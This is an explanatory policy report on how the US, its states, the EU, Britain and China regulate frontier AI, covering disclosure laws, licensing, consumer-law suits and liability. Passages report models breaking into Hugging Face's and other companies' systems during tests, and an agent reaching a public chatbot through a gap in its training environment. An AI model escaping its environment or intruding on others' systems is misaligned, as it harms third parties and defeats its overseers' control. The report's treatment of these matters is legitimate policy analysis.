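| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
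| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The House draft and the FRONTIER Act

Two texts in Congress from the summer of 2026 borrow heavily from the state laws, though neither has become law. One is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released on 4 June as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. Besides safety, the 269-page draft covers matters such as workforce training and research. Its safety provisions would impose reporting duties and outside audits on frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, and set civil penalties, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp,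 Tobey and colleagues, 2026).

Under the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a federally licensed independent verification organisation would carry out those audits. It would check whether a developer had complied with the law, as in Illinois. It would also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The draft also defines an incident more broadly than the states do. A loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would a failure of a model's safeguards.

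The FRONTIER Act is a separate bill with the same lead sponsors. They introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It covers only frontier AI, and its duties increase with the size of the developer. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Counting spending as well as revenue brings in a well-funded laboratory that has sold little so far.

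The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a framework, undergo an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's, and send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control would count as an incident even if it injured no one, as in the June draft, but the bill omits the draft's category for failed safeguards. The bill also separates two tasks that the draft gave to a single organisation. Any qualified auditor could check a large developer's compliance, but only a licensed verifier could judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate.

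The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to give its opinion on the plan. The Department would receive both within 30 days of the original report. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the company to suspend development, release or internal use of the model.

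Unlike the state laws, the bill also counts each day of a violation as a new violation. Each carries a fine of up to $1 million, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million.

### A plan that the company writes and can rewrite

Critics of SB 53 can point out that it sets no minimum for any of the framework's ten topics. A developer must describe how it sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it can set them wherever it likes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in July 2025 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans. The act gives California no power to reject a plan because it is weak. The European Commission can at least order a provider to reduce a risk that the provider considered acceptable.

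The developer can also change the plan. Suppose its framework has the same 30-point threshold for biological risk as in the European example, and a new model scores 34. The developer can raise the threshold to 40 and release the model without extra protections. The law gives it 30 days to publish the new threshold and its reasons. The act has no rule on which version applies in the meantime, so the attorney general might argue that the old threshold still applied on the day of release because it was the only one the public could see. A careful company would avoid this dispute by publishing the change on the morning of the release.

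Enforcement may even make the plans worse by encouraging companies to make vague promises. A company that promises to halt training at a defined point risks a penalty if it carries on, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" risks almost nothing. New York counteracts this incentive by requiring detail, and its new office could use its rulemaking power to require more.

Defenders of the law reply that a plan published under a legal mandate is still much more useful than a voluntary one. Before 2026 a company could quietly skip a test it had promised to run. A large developer that does so now can face a penalty, and a second one if it falsely claims to have run the test. The employees best placed to notice have legal protection if they report it. A company can still lawfully weaken its plan, but it must do so publicly and explain why, so journalists, customers and legislators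 have something specific to object to.

Publication also creates a benchmark that courts and legislators can use. In a lawsuit over harm, a claimant could use the developer's own framework, or a stricter one from a competitor, as evidence of what a careful company would have done. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies intact, though it doesn't oblige a court to accept the comparison. There is already some evidence that legislators build on disclosure laws. Illinois adopted California's ten topics and added an audit less than a year after California acted. The FRONTIER Act starts from nearly the same list and would require an official in the Department of Commerce to set minimum requirements for each topic.

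The reply works for broken promises, but it is much weaker for promises that a company withdraws just before they would start to cost money. A modest amendment could solve most of that problem by holding a model to the framework in force when its training began until the model is released, except where later changes make the framework stricter. California could adopt such a rule without deciding what good testing looks like. Setting a minimum requires that decision, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce official 180 days to make it.

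## The case for approval before training or release

Under a disclosure law, a company can release a model on the same day it publishes its risk assessment. Supporters of prior approval want the company to wait until a public authority has agreed that the model is safe enough. Drug companies, aircraft makers and operators of nuclear plants must already get this kind of approval.

Supporters of prior approval argue that some AI failures can't be undone. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes, but a developer can't get back copies of a model that the public has downloaded, and a pathogen made with a model's help would keep spreading after the company switched the model off. A needless delay also does harm, but the company can still release the model a few months later. Supporters conclude that the burden of proof should fall on the developer to show that a model is safe, rather than on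 the government to show that it is dangerous.

### From a white paper to bills in Congress

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of this view. It argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent the misuse of a released model, and models spread quickly. One option it discussed was licensing the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development. It was cautious about licensing, warning against overregulation and conceding that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

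American legislators have since proposed several versions. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct bill from December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA (2024). In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing.

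The most sweeping proposal is Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (September 2026), which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release.

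None of these bills has become law, and those still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Wilkins (2026) noted in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the party's moderates may not support the Sanders-Casar bill.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to turn the AI Security Institute, which currently advises and tests, into a regulator that issues licences. Its plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, specifies more precisely than most of the American bills what a company would need permission to do.

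### How a licence would work

A licensing law needs a trigger, and the usual one is training compute. ControlAI would require a licence to train any model above 10^25 operations. A second licence would cover data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A data centre running at exactly that speed would need

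10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds,

or a little over three years, to finish a training run at the threshold. The 90-day run in the earlier European example needs about 46 times that speed. The second licence would therefore cover many data centres that couldn't train a frontier model alone, which would help the regulator notice a developer that split a run among several of them.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets its threshold at 10^26, and the Secretary of Energy could change the definition only if Congress approved the change by resolution. Wilkins reported that under the Sanders-Casar bill, the head of the new agency would define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. This would be faster, but it would give one official a great deal of power over who needs permission.

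The applicant then has to submit evidence. In British nuclear and offshore oil regulation, the evidence is part of a safety case, a structured argument that an installation is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. A developer claiming that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen would have to show that its tests cover the difficult steps, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, that the model wasn't concealing any of it, and that users couldn't restore a removed ability by further training. If the regulator rejected any of these points, the developer's claim would be unsupported. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a similar explanation, but not for approval.

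The proposals differ most in what the regulator has to decide. Under ControlAI's plan, a developer that can't make a robust safety case may neither develop nor deploy the system. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires less than either. A developer must take part in the testing and hand over code, training data or model weights on request, but it could lawfully release the model even if the tests went badly. The bill is better understood as a way to collect evidence, since the Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements.

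Some licences would carry conditions, such as limiting a model to vetted users, and a changed model might need new approval. ControlAI would require a licence for applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that added no significant capability. The regulator would also need the power to suspend models, and ControlAI would let a board order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would separate this power from licensing. Developers would have to keep the ability to suspend their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

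The FRONTIER Act, described in the previous section, would license the private verifiers that check models. Under the U.S. House text, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but no official would have to agree before a release.

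### The burden of proof in drug law

American drug law requires the government to review a new drug before it is tested on people and again before it is sold. A company that wants to test a drug on people must first send its plan and laboratory data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company must show through well-controlled studies that it is safe and effective for a stated use, and wait for the agency's approval. A licence to train an AI model corresponds roughly to the first review, and a licence to release it to the second.

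Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill is closer to the older rule. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30, but the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would protect companies from a slow agency, but if the NSA had too few testers, models would be released unexamined, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from irreversible harm.

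The comparison with drugs has other limits. As Just Security points out, a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula, whereas a model can change after its assessment. Another difference is that the FDA can weigh a drug's risks against its benefits for the same patients, but if a model might help someone start an epidemic, most of the people at risk would never have chosen to use it.

### What exists in China and the United States

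Since August 2023, China has required a form of prior approval for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services requires providers of these services to register their models with the regulator and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into tests with numerical thresholds, covering 31 categories of risk.

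Zhang and colleagues found that these measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they urged regulators to add evaluations of catastrophic risk. A Chinese chatbot could fail its assessment over a political answer without ever being tested for skills that might help someone build a weapon. China's experience shows that a government can make providers wait for a review without preventing a competitive AI industry, but it is much weaker evidence that officials can judge the dangers that concern Western supporters of licensing.

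The United States has voluntary testing of AI models. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to work with what became the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release. CAISI's evaluations under the newer agreements focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

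In May 2026 this arrangement nearly became compulsory. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how quickly AI could find security holes in software, the White House considered requiring government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. The National Law Review reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to FDA review. An early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May, President Trump abandoned a draft with a 90-day review period. The order he signed on 2 June asks companies to give the government access for up to 30 days and states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance.

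The clearance proposal therefore did not become law, though companies may not feel free to refuse. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains that the director of the NSA makes the final decision on which models qualify, using a classified benchmark, and that companies that stay out risk scrutiny on national security grounds. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the detailed framework in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only".

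Even if that is right, it lacks most of what attracts supporters to licensing. The public can't see which models qualify or what counts as a bad result. The testing centre, since renamed, has a $10 million annual budget, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

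### Testing for a catastrophe that has not happened

A regulator that has to decide whether a model is safe needs a way to test it. There is no standard test yet for AI agents, which carry out many steps without supervision. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only whether an agent had completed its task, such as booking the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake made along the way.

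More testing doesn't easily solve the problem if the feared event is rare. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails catastrophically in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need around three million tests without a catastrophic failure. All of the tests would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in them as it does outside the laboratory.

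Supporters can answer that ignorance is a reason to withhold approval, just as a drug company can't sell a product without showing that it is safe. This position is consistent, but a licensing law that applied it strictly would ban the most capable models until the science matured. Sanders and Casar accept a pause for that kind of reason. To approve any of these models, a regulator would have to accept a lower standard, such as refusing models whose tests reveal a specified danger without adequate protection against it. Regulators could apply that standard now, and it would be stricter than the EU's system, but it would not prove that an approved model was safe.

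### Delay, favouritism and foreign rivals

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objected to the Sanders-Casar bill on the grounds that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs. This objection is stronger the longer approval takes. A 60-day review that cost the public $2 billion in lost benefits would still be worthwhile if it cut the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. An open-ended pause would have to cut that probability by far more. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a review or a pause would cut it, so people who agree about the arithmetic can still disagree about the law.

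Approval could also entrench the largest companies, which can best afford the paperwork. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI, and The Decoder attributed this to both safety concerns and business interests. A high compute threshold reduces the problem, because a start-up that can't pay for a training run of 10^26 operations wouldn't need a licence under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

Political favouritism is harder to prevent. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the June order could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But officials can exert this kind of pressure without a licensing statute. Days after the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026)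 called chaotic. A statute with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would give a company more protection than it has now.

A country can forbid the sale of an unapproved foreign model, as it can with an unapproved drug, but it can't easily stop people from downloading one. The June framework excludes open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a consultant who said it was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. If these are only months behind American models, waiting for approval could use up much of an American company's commercial lead. Its technical lead need not shrink, because the company can work on its next model while it waits. A pause on training would slow that work too, which is why Sanders and Casar also want international agreements and export controls.

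### Approval at release and the incidents of 2026

Requiring approval only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests. OpenAI would have had no reason to seek approval for a research prototype that it didn't plan to release. Meta has acknowledged a similar case, in which one of its models hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban wouldn't apply to such tests. Requiring approval might even increase the danger, since developers would have to run more tests to get it.

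The obvious remedy is to require permission earlier. A training licence could require a developer to isolate its test systems from the internet and let an inspector check the isolation before each series of tests. ControlAI also proposes prohibiting models from escaping their designated environments. Wilkins described the Sanders-Casar bill as giving officials complete access to a company's data centres. A prohibition on escape would have done little by itself, because Anthropic believed its models had no internet access, but an inspector who tested the connection could have found that they did.

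## The case for existing regulators and consumer law

Licensing and disclosure laws both put duties on the company that develops a model, before anyone knows what customers will do with it. Many lawyers and policymakers think legislators should focus on the uses instead. They argue that harm arises when someone applies AI to a particular task, such as deciding on a loan or reading a scan. Banks and hospitals already have regulators that know what a bad loan decision or a missed tumour looks like, and fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used AI. They therefore want legislators to leave AI to these regulators and the courts, and to pass new laws only to fill gaps.

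The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely instead on existing regulators with expertise in each sector and on industry-led standards. States could still enforce general laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection, against AI developers and users. They could not regulate AI development itself or penalise a developer because someone else broke the law with its model. Congress has not enacted these recommendations. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomed the recommendation against a new regulator.

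The argument that existing agencies have the relevant expertise predates the framework. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that no single set of rules could fit every use of a general-purpose technology, and that agencies already employ people who understand the industries concerned. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, published a similar argument, including the claim that an agency with power over all uses of AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. This is a good reason not to give one agency power over every use, but a weaker objection to a body that only checks how a handful of developers test their most capable models, since that body would not need to understand industries such as lending.

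Some people who want stricter regulation also favour using existing powers. Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed the powers that federal agencies could apply to AI, especially while Congress fails to act. But critics of the White House framework object to relying on existing powers alone. The consumer group Public Citizen said the framework would effectively mean no American regulation of AI, with a narrow exception, according to MLex's *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the framework protects the states' general consumer laws but not their newer privacy and AI laws.

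Britain has no general AI statute. Its regulators apply existing laws on matters such as data protection, product safety and employment, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill, as Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted, though it did include powers to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new products under controlled conditions. But in September a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework would always be sufficient. By December the government wanted to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

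### Who estimated the cost of new rules

Supporters also argue that new AI laws cost more than they save, and two American business groups have published estimates. One is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion through 2035 if Congress displaced state AI laws, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from extra tax revenue as the economy grows.

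CCIA reached its larger figure, $600 billion, by taking a forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and crediting all of that growth to preemption. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. If preemption caused a tenth of the growth, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, has also published an estimate of at most $269 billion for the same policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the $600 billion depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

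The other figures come from Crenshaw and Richards (2025), who wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030 under rules like Colorado's. The Chamber took another organisation's projection that the Colorado law would reduce the state's productivity by 1% and applied the same decline nationwide, so its national figures depend on that projection being right.

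Even if both groups' estimates are right, neither isolates the cost of making a few large developers test frontier models, and neither subtracts the value of any harm that the laws might prevent. Colorado's law is mainly about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, so it regulates uses of AI. CCIA counted every kind of state AI law, 131 of them in 2025. Crenshaw and Richards worry about a coffee shop owner who wants to use AI across state lines, but California's SB 53 puts no duties on the coffee shop. A developer could pass its own compliance costs on to customers, but these estimates don't show how large those costs would be.

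### Medical devices and road vehicles

Sector law can be demanding. Suppose a company wants to sell software that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. Because the software is sold for diagnosis, US law treats it as a medical device, and the FDA must clear it before sale. For a device of moderate risk, the maker usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. It might run the software on 1,000 X-rays that specialists have already read, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. If the software finds 188 of the 200, its sensitivity is 94%. If it wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, its specificity, the share of X-rays without a collapsed lung that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 95%. The FDA can compare these figures with the older device's and ask whether they hold for different scanners and groups of patients. The riskiest devices generally need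 clinical evidence of their own.

The maker may later want to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application, which is awkward for software that its maker could improve every month. The International Center for Law & Economics, which wants agencies to make more use of waivers and pilot programmes, has argued that existing rules are poorly suited to diagnostic algorithms that learn continuously. Congress dealt with part of the problem in 2022, when it let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. The plan sets out what the maker may change and which tests each new version must pass, such as keeping sensitivity at or above 94%. If a version passes, the maker can release it without applying again. The maker could not use the plan to add lung cancer detection, because that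 would be a new use.

The maker must also report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. If a fault appears, the maker usually recalls the device. A software recall can be an update that corrects the fault, or a warning to hospitals not to use the software with a certain scanner until the fault is corrected. Hospitals seldom have to send anything back. Most makers recall devices voluntarily, but the FDA can order a recall when a device would probably cause death or serious harm.

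American car makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and no agency approves it before sale. They can generally send new driving software to their cars without asking permission. (In Europe an authority must approve each type of vehicle, and an update that affects an approved feature may need further approval.) But if an American maker learns of a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, it must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, notify the owners and fix the defect for free. This duty applies even if no technical standard covers the part that failed, so the agency can act on a new kind of driving software before anyone has written a standard for it.

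In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because drivers could too easily misuse its Autopilot driver-assistance system. It sent the cars an over-the-air update with more alerts and controls to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, after further crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Sector regulation allowed the agency to identify a fault, have it remedied and check the remedy. However, the agency had crashes to investigate, and supporters of rules for frontier models hope to act before such harm occurs.

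A sector-based approach sometimes needs new statutes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives. Parliament could write those duties for this one use of AI because people already have a rough idea of what good driving is.

### A model sold for no particular use

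A general-purpose chatbot can also comment on an X-ray, but its developer doesn't have to submit it to the FDA if the chatbot isn't intended for diagnosis. Officials infer a product's intended use from its labels, its advertising and the maker's other statements. A developer can therefore stay outside device law by being careful about what it promises, even if millions of people ask its chatbot for medical advice. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the company's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a way of managing users' healthcare. If a developer made strong enough medical claims for its chatbot, the FDA might have grounds to treat it as a device.

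The dangers that concern supporters of frontier laws may not fall within any regulator's sector. The FDA can check whether diagnostic software finds collapsed lungs, but it has no reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Neither does a banking regulator whose banks use the same model. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were taking part in a developer's own tests, so there was no customer or regulated use.

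Supporters of existing law can reply that regulators should control the later steps. Making a pathogen takes materials and equipment, and a government can require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders. Such screening is sensible, and it would protect people from models that no developer's safety plan covers, including stolen ones. But this approach works only for dangers that involve a later step regulators can control. In the break-ins of 2026, no person chose the victims, and the companies attacked could have done little to control somebody else's experiment.

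A recall is also harder to carry out. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, lists the FDA's recall power among the powers AI regulators could draw on. That power would work for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can correct it much as Tesla changed its driving software, but it would not work for downloaded copies.

### How consumer law reaches safety testing

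Consumer protection law fills some of this gap because it applies across industries. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy, and according to the National Law Review it already applies consumer law to companies' claims about the accuracy and safety of their AI. Each state has a similar statute.

Under Florida's statute, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. To show substantial injury, Florida argues that the harm is large, that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

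The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deceived people by representing that ChatGPT was adequately tested, and that offering a dangerous product without adequate testing was unfair in itself. The deception claim is easier for a court to decide. If a company advertises four weeks of testing and does one, a judge can find that it misled people without knowing how many weeks are enough. Promising less protects a company from deception claims, as it does under a disclosure law, but not from unfairness claims, which require the judge to decide how much testing a developer owes the public.

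The penalties can be large. A Florida court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court treated each of 100,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, though courts may well count fewer violations.

Consumer law could also make disclosure statutes more effective. A developer that publishes a safety framework in California and ignores it has made a false statement that consumers in other states can read. An attorney general in one of those states might sue, though the developer would answer that hardly any consumers read such a document or rely on it when choosing a chatbot.

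### The cases against AI developers

On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to Lyn (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. They asked for documents on subjects including advertising, health data, children, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation of lawbreaking. OpenAI said it would engage constructively, and the inquiry appears to still be open.

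Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, alongside a separate criminal investigation. Besides its consumer-law claims, the state alleges negligence, defective design and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety). OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. The order would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state or calling it safe and reliable. The state's lawyers cited OpenAI's own warnings to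 support the request, writing that the company's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards. It had announced the pause three days earlier, after an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in its training environment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. OpenAI could end that pause whenever it judged its safeguards good enough, but the order Florida sought would require an outsider to agree first. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

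On 14 October another eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to protect children, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) noted in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the attorneys general had acted without waiting for federal AI rules. Kansas's attorney general told reporters that the states would not "hold our breath" for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Most of the states' demands concern chatbots and young users, but they also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

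The most ambitious case is a private lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups rely on Section 17200, California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies have violated the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI, created a public nuisance and endangered other people's computer systems. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

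The case is at an early stage, and the groups must first show that they have the right to sue. A private claimant under Section 17200 must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued an insurer, but it did not count money spent on the lawsuit itself.

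### The government as a customer

A government can also impose safety practices through its contracts. It can refuse, often without a new statute, to buy a model unless the developer shows its test results. The National Law Review observed that obligations in federal contracts often spread to the wider market. Under the White House framework, states would keep the power to set requirements for the AI they buy or use, even if they lost the power to regulate AI development.

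The Pentagon, by contrast, has used its purchasing power against a developer's safety limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Purchasing power therefore supports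 whichever safety policy the buyer prefers, and a developer that keeps a limit the buyer opposes may lose more than one contract.

### Leaving safe development to judges

If Florida gets its injunction, a judge in Highlands County will have created something close to a licensing requirement for AI development. Somebody would have to choose the third party, decide what evidence it should demand, and say how much risk is acceptable. Supporters of licensing want a statute and a specialised agency to make those decisions. A judge would also need a way to compare models' capabilities under the order Public Citizen wants, which looks simpler because it would only freeze capability. A new model may be better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at hacking.

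Judges decide technical disputes with the help of expert witnesses, and they could borrow a standard from the EU's Code of Practice or from published safety frameworks. An order requiring OpenAI to follow its published framework would be much easier to justify and supervise than a general ban on development. It would also be more modest than what Florida has asked for.

Florida also faces a territorial problem. Tom's Hardware noted that the provision the state relies on makes an injunction effective "throughout the state", and doubted that such an injunction could control development elsewhere. Florida might have more success with an order against offering an untested model to people in Florida.

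The lawsuits also complicate the White House's framework, which would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general consumer law against developers. Florida is using general consumer law to try to regulate development. Congress could prevent this, but only by limiting the consumer laws that the framework promises to preserve. If it doesn't, nine state courts could each reach a different view of adequate testing in the cases that Florida and eight other states have already filed. Companies that object to conflicting state statutes would then face conflicting judgments, with less warning, because a statute sets out a developer's duties before anyone sues.

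## The case for civil liability

Civil liability lets injured people bring the case themselves, whereas in a suit by an attorney general the state decides what to ask for. Supporters argue that the developer knows more about its model's risks than any legislator or regulator. If it has to pay for the harm, they argue, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and nobody else has to decide whether that is a longer test, a better filter or a later release.

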